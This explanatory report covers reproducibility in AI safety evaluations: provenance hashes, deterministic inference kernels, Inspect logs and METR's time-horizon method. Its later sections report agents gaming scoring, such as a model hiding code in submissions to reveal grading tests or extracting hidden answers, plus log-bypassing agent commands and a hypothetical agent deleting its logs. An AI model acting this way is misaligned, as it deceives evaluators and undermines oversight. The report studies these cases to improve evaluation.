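Now suppose the evaluator reaches the model over the internet under a name like "assistant-latest", and the company replaces the model behind that name without announcing it. The prompts, settings, code and container have not changed, so the workflow manager reuses the stored replies, and the evaluator reports 82% for a model that customers can no longer use.

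A colleague who starts from an empty folder gets new replies, as in the last column of the table. The hashes match before the query step and differ after it. The difference doesn't prove that the model has changed, because a language model's replies can vary even at a fixed seed. If the refusal rate falls from 82% to 50%, a new model is a likely explanation, but if it falls only to 80%, the colleague can't tell whether the model has changed.

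The engineer can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version of the model, if the company offers one. She can also save the time of each call and any version number returned with the reply. If she made the test date a setting of the query rule, changing the date would force a new query. These steps still rely on the company to label its models accurately. If the evaluator runs an open-weight model itself, the weights can be an ordinary input file, and a different model will have a different hash.

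In *Inspectable AI for Science*, Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) kept a similar record when they used a language model to help draft a literature review. The record includes the model family, its settings and a hash of the input, with a warning that rerunning the model may produce different text.

### Sharing a run with other people

To let others check the 82%, the evaluator has to send them the files and explain how they fit together. RO-Crate is a general format for packaging research files with a machine-readable description of each one. Workflow Run RO-Crate extends it to record what happened in a particular workflow run. The extension builds on the PROV model and is designed to make records from different workflow managers compatible.

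For the refusal test, the package could contain the five output files, the rules, the template and the rubric. Its description would state, for example, that the scoring step used `responses.jsonl` and `rubric.md` to make `scores.jsonl`. A recipient could check the hashes, read the replies and score them with a different rubric without access to the model, even after the company had withdrawn it.

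Some of the prompts may be too dangerous to share. Binkyte and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. Their conversations with the model would have revealed their identities to anonymous reviewers, so they removed the text and left its hashes in the package. An evaluator could do the same with dangerous prompts and show the originals to a confidential panel like the one Vishwarupe and colleagues propose. The panel could use the hashes to confirm that it had the right files, but other readers would have to trust the panel.

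Detailed records can be hard for people to use. *Workflow Cards* (2026) proposes a short summary of each run, with its code version, hardware, settings, steps and main files. A tilde marks any value that the software failed to record. In a test on a climate-forecasting workflow, language models' answers scored nearly twice as high when the models had this summary as when they searched a database of the same records.

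### What experiment trackers add

A workflow manager records which files go into a step and which come out, but little about what happens during the step. That may be enough for the refusal test, where each step is short. But if the evaluator trained its own scoring model, the training could take hours and go wrong halfway through. MLflow and similar trackers record what happens during such a step.

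The engineer adds a few commands to the training script. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *yProv4ML*, describe a tracker that works in much the same way as MLflow and collects three kinds of information:

- parameters, which the script records once, such as the learning rate
- metrics, which change during the run, such as the error rate or energy use
- artifacts, such as datasets and saved copies of the model

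With either tracker, the engineer can compare runs and see which settings worked best. An auditor with the same access could also see runs that the developer left out of its report, as long as the developer tracked every run and deleted none.

yProv4ML differs mainly in the record it produces. Padovani and colleagues complain that MLflow and similar tools store information in formats of their own and pay little attention to where files came from. yProv4ML saves its records in a standard PROV format, which other provenance software can read. They were promoting an alternative to MLflow, though, and other researchers have built a tool, MLflow2PROV, that converts MLflow's records to PROV. yProv4ML can also link its records to those of a companion tool for workflows, so that a reader can go from the list of steps to the details of one training run.

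None of this guarantees that someone can rerun the training. In *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, a second 2025 paper, Padovani and colleagues write that they hope to let researchers repeat an experiment from its yProv4ML file alone, but that this was not yet possible.

### An audit with 34 matching hashes

In 2026, researchers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, audited records of this kind. The company uses AI agents to test ideas from published papers on its recommendation systems, and the agents' experiments had produced 14 candidate claims about what works. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (Zhuang, Lao and colleagues, 2027) reports that the researchers' system accepted eight claims as useful changes and one as a warning about an approach that fails, and withheld the other five. The nine accepted claims cited 34 source files, all of which matched the hashes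 in the company's archive.

This is good evidence that the files were the ones the team had archived, with no accidental damage or later edits, so anyone tracing a claim to its source would find the original file.

But the same team ran the experiments, kept the archive and did the audit. Someone who controlled both the files and the stored hashes could have changed them together. As in the Duke case, ruling this out requires a copy or a hash held by someone independent. *Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (2026), a paper on a different topic, describes its published list of file hashes as an integrity check and "not a trusted timestamp or third-party attestation". *ReproBridge* (2026), a system for making published machine-learning code easier to rerun, uses an independent auditor that also checks when each script ran.

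Matching hashes also can't show that a claim is true. Zhuang and colleagues withheld five claims for other reasons, such as too little evidence or a comparison that mixed several changes. In one case, the agent had tried to fix a weak signal in a model by changing the model's starting values. The signal stayed weak and accuracy hardly changed, so the experiment had not identified the cause.

Even the accepted claims did not always hold on another model. Zhuang and colleagues tested five changes that their reviewers expected to carry over. Three improved the other model, one made almost no difference and one made it worse. They ran each test only once, so chance may explain some of these results. Still, no one could have predicted any of them from the hashes of the original files.

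### Costs

Someone has to write the rules, build the containers and decide what each contract should require. For the refusal test, this might take a day for an engineer who already knows Snakemake and several days for one who doesn't. Larger projects need more work. The expert-written workflows for Zuo and colleagues' hospital scans had 11 to 20 rules each. Padovani and colleagues attribute the limited use of provenance tools in machine learning to this extra work, the volume of data and benefits that often come later.

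Storage needs depend on the experiment. The refusal test's 200 replies would fit in a few megabytes, but an interpretability study might also save the model's activations. For a model with 80 layers, saving 8,192 two-byte numbers per token at each layer would take about 262 gigabytes for 200 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. Keeping the results of every rerun would multiply that. The records themselves can also be large. Padovani and colleagues cut one from 40 megabytes to under 3 by moving its measurements out of the text file and into a format designed for numbers.

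Workflow managers are least convenient when researchers are still working out what to test. An engineer might change the rubric 20 times in an afternoon while she reads replies, and a notebook is better for that. Automatic reruns can also be a nuisance. One user complained on Snakemake's issue tracker that tidying a script's layout, without changing what it did, made Snakemake schedule the step to rerun. He could avoid this by setting Snakemake to check only file times, but then it would miss real changes to code and settings.

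A reasonable compromise is to explore in a notebook and move the test into a workflow before the run that counts, much as the Institute of Medicine asked researchers to lock a cancer test before using it on patients. pAI/MSc similarly applies looser checks to exploratory runs and stricter ones to runs meant to produce a paper.

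## Deterministic inference: getting the same output from a language model twice

When the colleague in the refusal test queried the model again, a drop from 82% to 80% could have come from a new model or from ordinary variation in the replies. Deterministic inference, which means running a model so that the same input and seed always give the same output, would rule out ordinary variation. If the replies still differed, the model, the software or the hardware must have changed.

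A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it scores every possible next token. The software converts the scores into probabilities and uses the seed to draw a token at random. At temperature 0 it skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token, but replies still vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated prompts at temperature 0 and found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

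### Why the order of addition matters

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from an AI company, illustrates the underlying cause with two sums:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is 1 followed by 20 zeros. The computer keeps only about 16 significant digits, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 changes nothing. In the second sum, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The post also takes eight numbers that should add up to zero and sums them in 10,000 random orders. This gives 102 different answers, all very close to zero.

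A model's scores come from a long series of such sums. Graphics processors do many additions at once, and in ordinary text generation the order of those additions is fixed for a given workload but changes when the workload changes. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times, every result matched to the last bit. This counts against a common explanation, that the order depends on which of a processor's cores happens to finish first.

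### How other people's requests change a reply

A server processes requests in batches, and requests can join or leave a batch between one token and the next. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which four numbers, a, b, c and d, are added. With one request, part of the processor would otherwise sit idle, so the software splits the sum between two cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each core computes whole sums, adding a + b + c + d from left to right.

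Suppose a is 1000, the other three numbers are each 4, and the computer rounds every result to three significant digits. In the split version, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, 4 + 4 makes 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Adding from left to right, the computer rounds away each 4 and gets 1000. The exact answer is 1012.

Real differences are far smaller and usually have no effect. But if two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change can change which one scores higher. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text can diverge, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains.

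Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the lab changed how the software performed its arithmetic, all 1,000 replies were identical.

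The content of the other requests in a batch usually doesn't affect a request's output. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) changed the text of the neighbouring requests but not their number, and the first request's output never changed. Some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many "expert" sub-networks, may be an exception. If each expert has limited capacity, the experts available to a token can depend on what else is in the batch (*DiFR*, 2025).

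### Kernels that always add in the same order

A kernel is a program that runs an operation on a graphics processor. A batch-invariant kernel gives a request the same result to the last bit, whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite the kernels for the three operations that involve long sums to make them batch-invariant.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent each token, which requires adding up their squares. The usual kernel gives each token to one core, but when there are fewer tokens than cores, it splits each sum across several cores. The simplest fix is never to split a sum. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

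Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation. Standard kernels divide the result into tiles and compute each tile on one core, but they change the tile size or split the sums when the batch is small. The batch-invariant version uses the same tile size and summation method for every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's version was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

Attention, which combines information from all the earlier tokens, is the hardest operation to make batch-invariant. Its sums get longer as the text does, and the model generates only one new token per request at a time, so a kernel that never split the sums would be very slow. Kernels usually divide the earlier tokens evenly among however many cores are free, so 1,000 tokens over four cores make four groups of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the group size instead. With a size of 256, 1,000 tokens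 always make three groups of 256 and one of 232.

The result of attention also depends on how the server stores earlier work. Suppose the server has saved its results for 80 tokens, receives 48 more, and processes tokens in blocks of 32. If the kernel handles the saved and new tokens separately, it needs five blocks, three for the saved tokens and two for the new ones. If it handles all 128 together, it needs four, so the order of addition changes. To keep the order the same, the kernel has to combine the saved and new tokens before it starts adding.

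On one graphics processor, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests to Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, or 42 after some improvements to its attention computation.

### Seeded sampling and repeatable training

Two weeks later, developers added the method to SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests that ran prompts 50 times, either alone, mixed with other prompts, or with different amounts of shared text. In the normal mode, one prompt produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials. The deterministic mode produced one output per prompt in every test, with each of three attention libraries. It was slower than the normal mode, by 34% on average with the two fastest libraries and by up to 55% with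 the third. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Most evaluations use a temperature above 0, so they also need the random draws to repeat. In ordinary sampling, the random numbers that a request receives can depend on its place in the batch. SGLang instead computes them from the request's own seed, using a method called Gumbel noise. It picks the token i with the largest value of

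sᵢ / T + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the token's score, T is the temperature, and uᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that a hash function generates from the seed. Over many seeds, the formula selects each token in proportion to its probability. For example, at temperature 1, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 have probabilities of 73% and 27%. If a seed gives them noise of 0.1 and 1.4, their totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the formula selects the less likely token every time it runs with that seed.

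SGLang's developers also worked with the team behind slime, a framework for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model generates attempts at a task and the trainer adjusts its weights to favour the successful ones. Two separate training runs on Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. Deterministic text generation was not enough to achieve this, because training also includes a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, and some of its standard kernels add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. The team had to switch to an older attention library and turn on deterministic settings in several other programs.

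If a model learned to cheat during such a run, a researcher could repeat the training and save the weights at the step where the cheating began. Deterministic kernels can also make training more stable. They can remove the slight differences that often arise between the probabilities computed by the software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when the two programs gave different results, but not when their results were identical.

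### What works in late 2026

In 2025, SGLang's deterministic mode worked only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and only on one or two processors. This excluded many of the largest open-weight models, which are mixtures of experts that need several processors.

Both limitations have since eased. SGLang's documentation now includes an example with a mixture-of-experts model. vLLM, another popular open-source program, has its own deterministic mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes this mode as still in beta, but its list of tested models includes DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, both mixtures of experts. When vLLM splits a model across processors, it now adds their results in a fixed order, except for some unusual model sizes, which none of the tested models have.

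In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested SGLang and vLLM on four processors, with a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model of 70 billion parameters. Both programs' deterministic modes passed every test of batch size, but SGLang took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as in its normal mode, and vLLM 2.8 to 10.3 times, with the largest slowdowns on busy servers. Their own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It lets the software keep its fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing which one it uses. Zhao and colleagues' CoRun also keeps the standard kernels. It processes each prompt alone, then adds dummy requests so that the batch is always the same size while the model writes. An evaluator that runs a few thousand prompts on its own machines can probably tolerate any of these slowdowns. The larger ones matter more to a company with millions of users,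 though *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built deterministic kernels into both training and inference with little slowdown.

Passing a test of batch size doesn't make a system fully deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared every bit of the models' scores under four kinds of change, using the deterministic modes of both programs. In the table, FA3 and Triton are attention libraries, and each cell gives the number of comparisons that matched:

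| Program and library | Model | Different batches | Prompt read in pieces | Text written or read | Prompt partly saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang, FA3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
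| vLLM, FA3 | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FA3 | Gemma 3 4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

The "text written or read" column compares the scores a model computes while writing a reply with those it computes when someone feeds the same reply back in, as an auditor would to check a saved transcript. A mismatch in the table doesn't necessarily change any words, since most score differences are too small. Gemma 3 is missing from vLLM's list of tested models, so an evaluator should check the list before relying on the mode.

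Vosti, a system built by Qin and colleagues, produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved mathematically that its scheduling and kernels cannot change a request's scores, under some assumptions about the compiler and hardware. So far it runs only dense models on a single processor. They point out that a deterministic program can still be wrong, for example one that always returns zeros.

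Seeded sampling can also fail to reproduce outputs. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used temperature 0 or top-p sampling. The outputs stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling, so evaluators shouldn't mix sampling settings on one server.

None of these modes guarantees the same result on different hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that each generation of Nvidia chips rounds differently inside its matrix units, in ways Nvidia hasn't officially documented. Splitting a model across eight processors instead of four can also change the result. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, a 2026 conference paper, addresses that problem.

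### Hosted models

Customers who reach a model through a company's servers can't turn on a deterministic mode themselves. They get whatever controls the company offers:

- OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed setting that gives "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, along with a fingerprint that changes when OpenAI changes its systems. The page is undated and its examples use old models.
- Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, warns that replies can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match.
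- Cohere, a Canadian company, makes the strongest promise, that the same seed will produce the same tokens. But it adds that updates to the model may invalidate the seed.
- Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2, its leading public model, to leave out temperature and two related settings, and some values return an error. For models that do accept temperature, a note in Anthropic's programming library warns that even 0 won't be fully deterministic.

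Other reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, also reject the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, set it to 0 on every call and found that only some models used it. A safety report that says "we ran all models at temperature 0" may therefore be wrong about several of them.

These are often the models whose safety matters most. Outsiders usually can't reproduce the models' replies exactly, so they have to compare the overall results of repeated runs.

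### Tests of agents

Deterministic inference gives the same output only when the model receives the same input. An agent's input includes the results of everything it has done so far, and much of this input comes from outside the model.

Even with the same weights and seed, an agent can act differently on a second run if its tools return different text. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to break into a practice computer network. On Monday, a scan takes 50 seconds and finds four machines. On Tuesday, the server is busier, the scan reaches its 60-second limit, and the agent sees only three. The model now gets different text and tries something else. A slow connection, new web search results, an updated software package or a timestamp in the output could have the same effect.

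The evaluator can remove some of this variation by keeping the practice network on one machine, storing local copies of packages and web pages, and setting the clock to a fixed time. It can also record every answer from an outside service and replay it later. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) suggests a similar method for programs that call a hosted model, in which saved responses replace new calls. But a recording covers only the requests the agent made the first time, so it contains no answer if someone changes the prompt and the agent searches for something new.

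Many of these tests use a second language model as a grader, and its verdicts can vary for the same reasons. If the grader is a hosted model, the same transcript might pass one day and fail the next. If an evaluator runs an open-weight grader in deterministic mode, the same transcript always gets the same verdict, though a slightly different transcript may get a different one.

### When an exact copy is worth the cost

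Exact reproduction is most useful for debugging. If an engineer updates the harness and the model's replies change, she needs to know whether the update caused the change. If the model is deterministic, even one changed word is evidence that it did; otherwise, she has to run both versions many times and compare averages. Exact reproduction also helps her study rare failures. If an agent deletes its own logs once in 1,000 runs, she can replay that run and measure the model's activations. For most purposes, she could instead feed the saved transcript through a nondeterministic system, which would give almost the same activations.

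The other strong case for deterministic inference is audit by replay, in which an auditor reruns a sample of a developer's computations and checks that the outputs match. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, wants to use this to verify agreements between countries that don't trust each other. If auditors have to accept approximate matches, a cheating operator could hide messages in the differences or run extra work alongside the declared requests. Requiring exact matches would leave much less room for either.

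Cankaya found that ordinary software, without batch-invariant kernels, could repeat a run to the last bit if the operator recorded and reused the same type of chip, software versions, number format, number of chips sharing the model, and batch size at each step. The outputs matched even on different cards of the same type from two cloud companies. The exception was a kernel for some compressed models that added numbers in whatever order the cores finished. Cankaya also built a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact output of several Nvidia chips, so an auditor might not need the same hardware. The auditor would still need the weights, and replaying the declared runs wouldn't reveal any that the developer had hidden.

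For most scientific claims, repeated sampling is more useful than reproducing an output exactly. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems on a server in its normal mode under three levels of load. On the mixture-of-experts model, the load changed the text of 790 answers but the final number in only 33. Accuracy was 93.7%, 93.9% and 94.0%, so each run would have led to the same conclusion about how well the model solves these problems.

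*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that small rounding differences affect reasoning models most, because an early change can redirect a long chain of thought. Zhao and colleagues cite tests of hosted models in which the best and worst of several supposedly identical runs differed by up to 70% on some tasks. Reproducing one run exactly wouldn't solve this problem, because it takes several runs to show how much a result depends on chance, as the Institute of Medicine advised for cancer tests.

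Repeating a deterministic run with the same seed doesn't help find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 1% of its replies to a certain prompt. Running it 300 times with the same seed in deterministic mode would produce the same reply every time, almost certainly a safe one, whereas using 300 different seeds would give a 95% chance of at least one dangerous reply.

An evaluator with its own copy of the model can run each prompt in deterministic mode once for each seed in a published list. The spread of results shows how the model usually behaves, and anyone with the same hardware and software can repeat any single run. In SGLang, the evaluator has to set the seeds explicitly, because deterministic mode otherwise uses seed 42 for every request.

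## Recording and repeating a safety evaluation: Inspect and METR's time-horizon tests

Outside evaluators usually can't reproduce a hosted model's replies exactly, so they need a detailed record of the original test and enough repeated runs to tell a real difference from chance. Inspect, a free framework for testing language models, produces such records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, started Inspect and released it in 2024. METR, a California nonprofit that tests how well AI agents handle long tasks, has since moved its best-known measurement, the time horizon, to Inspect.

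### How an Inspect evaluation works

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a test that used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. In each one, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. A simplified version of the test might look like this in Inspect:

```
@task
def find_the_flag():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("challenges.jsonl"),
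        solver=react(tools=[bash(), python()]),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
        epochs=10,
        token_limit=2_500_000,
    )
```

The task is the whole test, and its main parts are:

- the dataset, which holds the challenges and the correct flags
- the solver, the procedure that gets an answer out of the model. Here it is a loop in which the model reasons, runs a command, reads the result and continues
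- the scorer, which checks whether the answer contains the correct flag. For open-ended answers, a second model can do the grading
- the sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run commands without touching the evaluator's own machine

"Epochs" is Inspect's word for repeated attempts, so this test makes 400 attempts in all. Each can use up to 2.5 million tokens.

Because the parts are separate, a second evaluator can swap in another model without changing anything else. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) covers only benchmarks that already had an Inspect version, partly to avoid differences caused by the harness and environment.

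### What the log contains and what it misses

Inspect saves a log of every run by default. Documentation from UK AISI and its guide to the *Log Viewer* list much of what the log contains:

- the task, the model's name, the time, and whether the run finished or stopped with an error
- the solvers and the model's settings
- the version of the evaluation code, and details of the dataset and scorer
- each item, with the model's output and the correct answer
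- the number of tokens used

For agents, the log also includes tool calls and their results. An evaluator can compare several attempts at the same item. In an example from UK AISI, the model failed an item on the first of four attempts because it had trouble writing a correct function call. Finding such errors in the log can help evaluators avoid mistaking them for failures of reasoning.

The log can't record what happens on a provider's servers, such as an unannounced change of model or a hidden instruction added to each request. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer systems, excluded routers (services that choose a model for each request) because vendors can change the choice without notice. It used fixed model versions instead and recorded the version of each agent program. Evaluators also depend on the provider for the model's raw reasoning, which they may need to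 tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one.

Even on the evaluator's own machine, the log covers only what passes through Inspect. A UK AISI changelog includes a fix to stop agent commands from bypassing the transcript. The evaluator also controls the file and could delete the log of a bad run. People need Inspect's functions for reading and writing logs to correct scores, but an evaluator could also use them to alter a result. As with Duke's patient data, an outsider would need an independent copy or hash to notice either.

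### Rebuilding 70 evaluations from their papers

AISI, the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact created inspect_evals, a public collection of evaluations for Inspect. Most come from published papers, and teams of five to ten volunteer engineers rebuild them over five weeks. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes lessons from the first eight months, after which the collection had more than 70 evaluations.

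To check a new version, the team runs a leading model on it and compares the score with the original result. The team investigates any gap of more than 5%. Such gaps are "fairly common", because authors often leave out settings such as the temperature or the exact address they used to reach the model. Some of the original code also had bugs.

Contributors run the whole dataset when they can afford to, but often run only a random sample that costs at most $100 or covers 10% to 20% of the items. A sample adds noise and can miss rare items that matter. Agent tests are harder to check because they may have only a few tasks, and the agent may fail them all. A broken tool would produce the same score of zero as an incapable model, so contributors have to read the logs. Whenever someone updates an evaluation, someone else has to repeat the manual checks.

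Abbas and colleagues also acknowledge that an error in a shared collection's evaluation affects everyone who uses that evaluation. Two laboratories could then get the same result and both be wrong. Abbas and colleagues also suggest a shared database of trusted logs, so that organisations don't all pay to repeat the same runs.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measure, the time horizon, describes how difficult a task an AI agent can complete, using the time a skilled person would need. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The agent itself may finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

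1. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, or about 1,000 runs in total.
3. Language models, keyword searches and people look for runs that may have cheated. Several reviewers then decide which scores to change.
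4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and β = 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour.

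METR first ran these tests on its own system, Vivaria. In January 2026 it announced Time Horizon 1.1, for which it moved the tests to Inspect, enlarged the set to 228 tasks and tested models again. The 50% estimates changed as follows:

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 9 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 19 minutes | 11 minutes |
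| o3 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while the older GPT-4 model's fell by more than half. These shifts made progress look faster, and METR now estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, a rate about 20% faster than before. The models hadn't changed, so anyone who compared one model's old estimate with another's new estimate would have mistaken some of the effect of changing the test for a difference in ability. METR avoided this by retesting models and publishing the two series under separate names.

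METR revised its estimates again on 3 March 2026, this time without new runs, because it had found a mistake in its curve fitting. An extra term in the calculation penalised steep curves and made all the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting this lowered recent models' 50% estimates by up to 20%. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so an outsider can repeat this calculation exactly, but not most of the runs, because METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private to prevent developers from training on them.

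Other choices in the analysis have no single right answer. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried several of them on Claude Opus 4.6, whose standard estimate was about 12 hours. Using only the private tasks lowered this to 7 hours 11 minutes. In another test, METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the estimate fell to 9 hours even though the model now had a better record. Removing those few failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

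Most of these alternatives fell within METR's published margins of error, which often extend a factor of two in either direction. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. No task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Runs that gamed the scoring

METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited flaws in the tasks or scoring in some of its successful runs. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those successes.

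To make this correction, reviewers had to read what the agent did. A table of passes and failures would not have been enough, because a run counts as a pass whether the agent stole the answer or worked it out. A rerun probably wouldn't have helped either, just as it wouldn't have exposed the do-nothing agent in τ-bench.

Three months later, METR had a harder case with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

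| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. Counting them as successes credits the agent for a skill the test was not meant to measure. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

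Readers outside METR could not check the review of these runs. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR reports that OpenAI's review didn't alter the post's conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on private information, and that the public shouldn't treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

### Reading the logs

Logs can also show that a score is too low. Dubois and colleagues found Cybench scores lower than they expected, so they read some of the failed attempts. In several, the agent had refused a step it called "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. The test was supposed to measure hacking ability, but a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it for someone who gets around its safeguards.

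Dubois and colleagues first tried to count the refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able". This found a few but missed many others because models worded their refusals differently. They recommend using a language model for such searches and checking a sample of its answers by hand. Logs can be too long for people to read in full. Those for *ResearchGym* (2026), a test in which agents do AI research, run to more than 40 million tokens.

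*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects other errors that people found by reading logs. A scoring bug had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16% on HCAST, the set that supplies most of METR's tasks. Some agents had found answers to hacking challenges on blogs. Kirgis and colleagues also studied τ-bench's airline tasks themselves, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered leading agents' scores by nearly 50%. These scores were the share of tasks that an agent passed on all five attempts.

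Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should always analyse logs, because benchmark designers can't anticipate every trick. But log analysis also requires judgement. Two reviewers may disagree about whether an agent cheated or found a clever solution, and an automated reader can miss cases or raise false alarms. For someone else to repeat the analysis, evaluators have to save the automated reader's instructions and a list of the scores they changed. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend logging the grader's input, rubric and decision.

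### How settings change the score

Two laboratories can run the same evaluation honestly and log it cleanly but still get different scores if their settings differ. The harness alone can have a large effect. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, compares Terminal-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.6 in several harnesses. The success rate varies by 20 percentage points or more, which is about the difference between one generation of models and the next.

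The token budget also affects results. In one of UK AISI's simulated networks for hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Older models tended to get stuck, so a larger budget mainly raised the cost. But UK AISI found that since November 2025, recent models have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in cybersecurity tests.

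A small token budget limits agents most on long tasks. The Decoder reported that UK AISI compared agents' token use with human working time across 289 tasks from METR's tests and its own. A task that takes a person one minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a one-week task takes billions. A limit of 2.5 million tokens, like the one in the Cybench example, could therefore stop an agent partway through a task it would otherwise have finished. AISI still uses that limit for its time horizons so it can compare new models with old ones.

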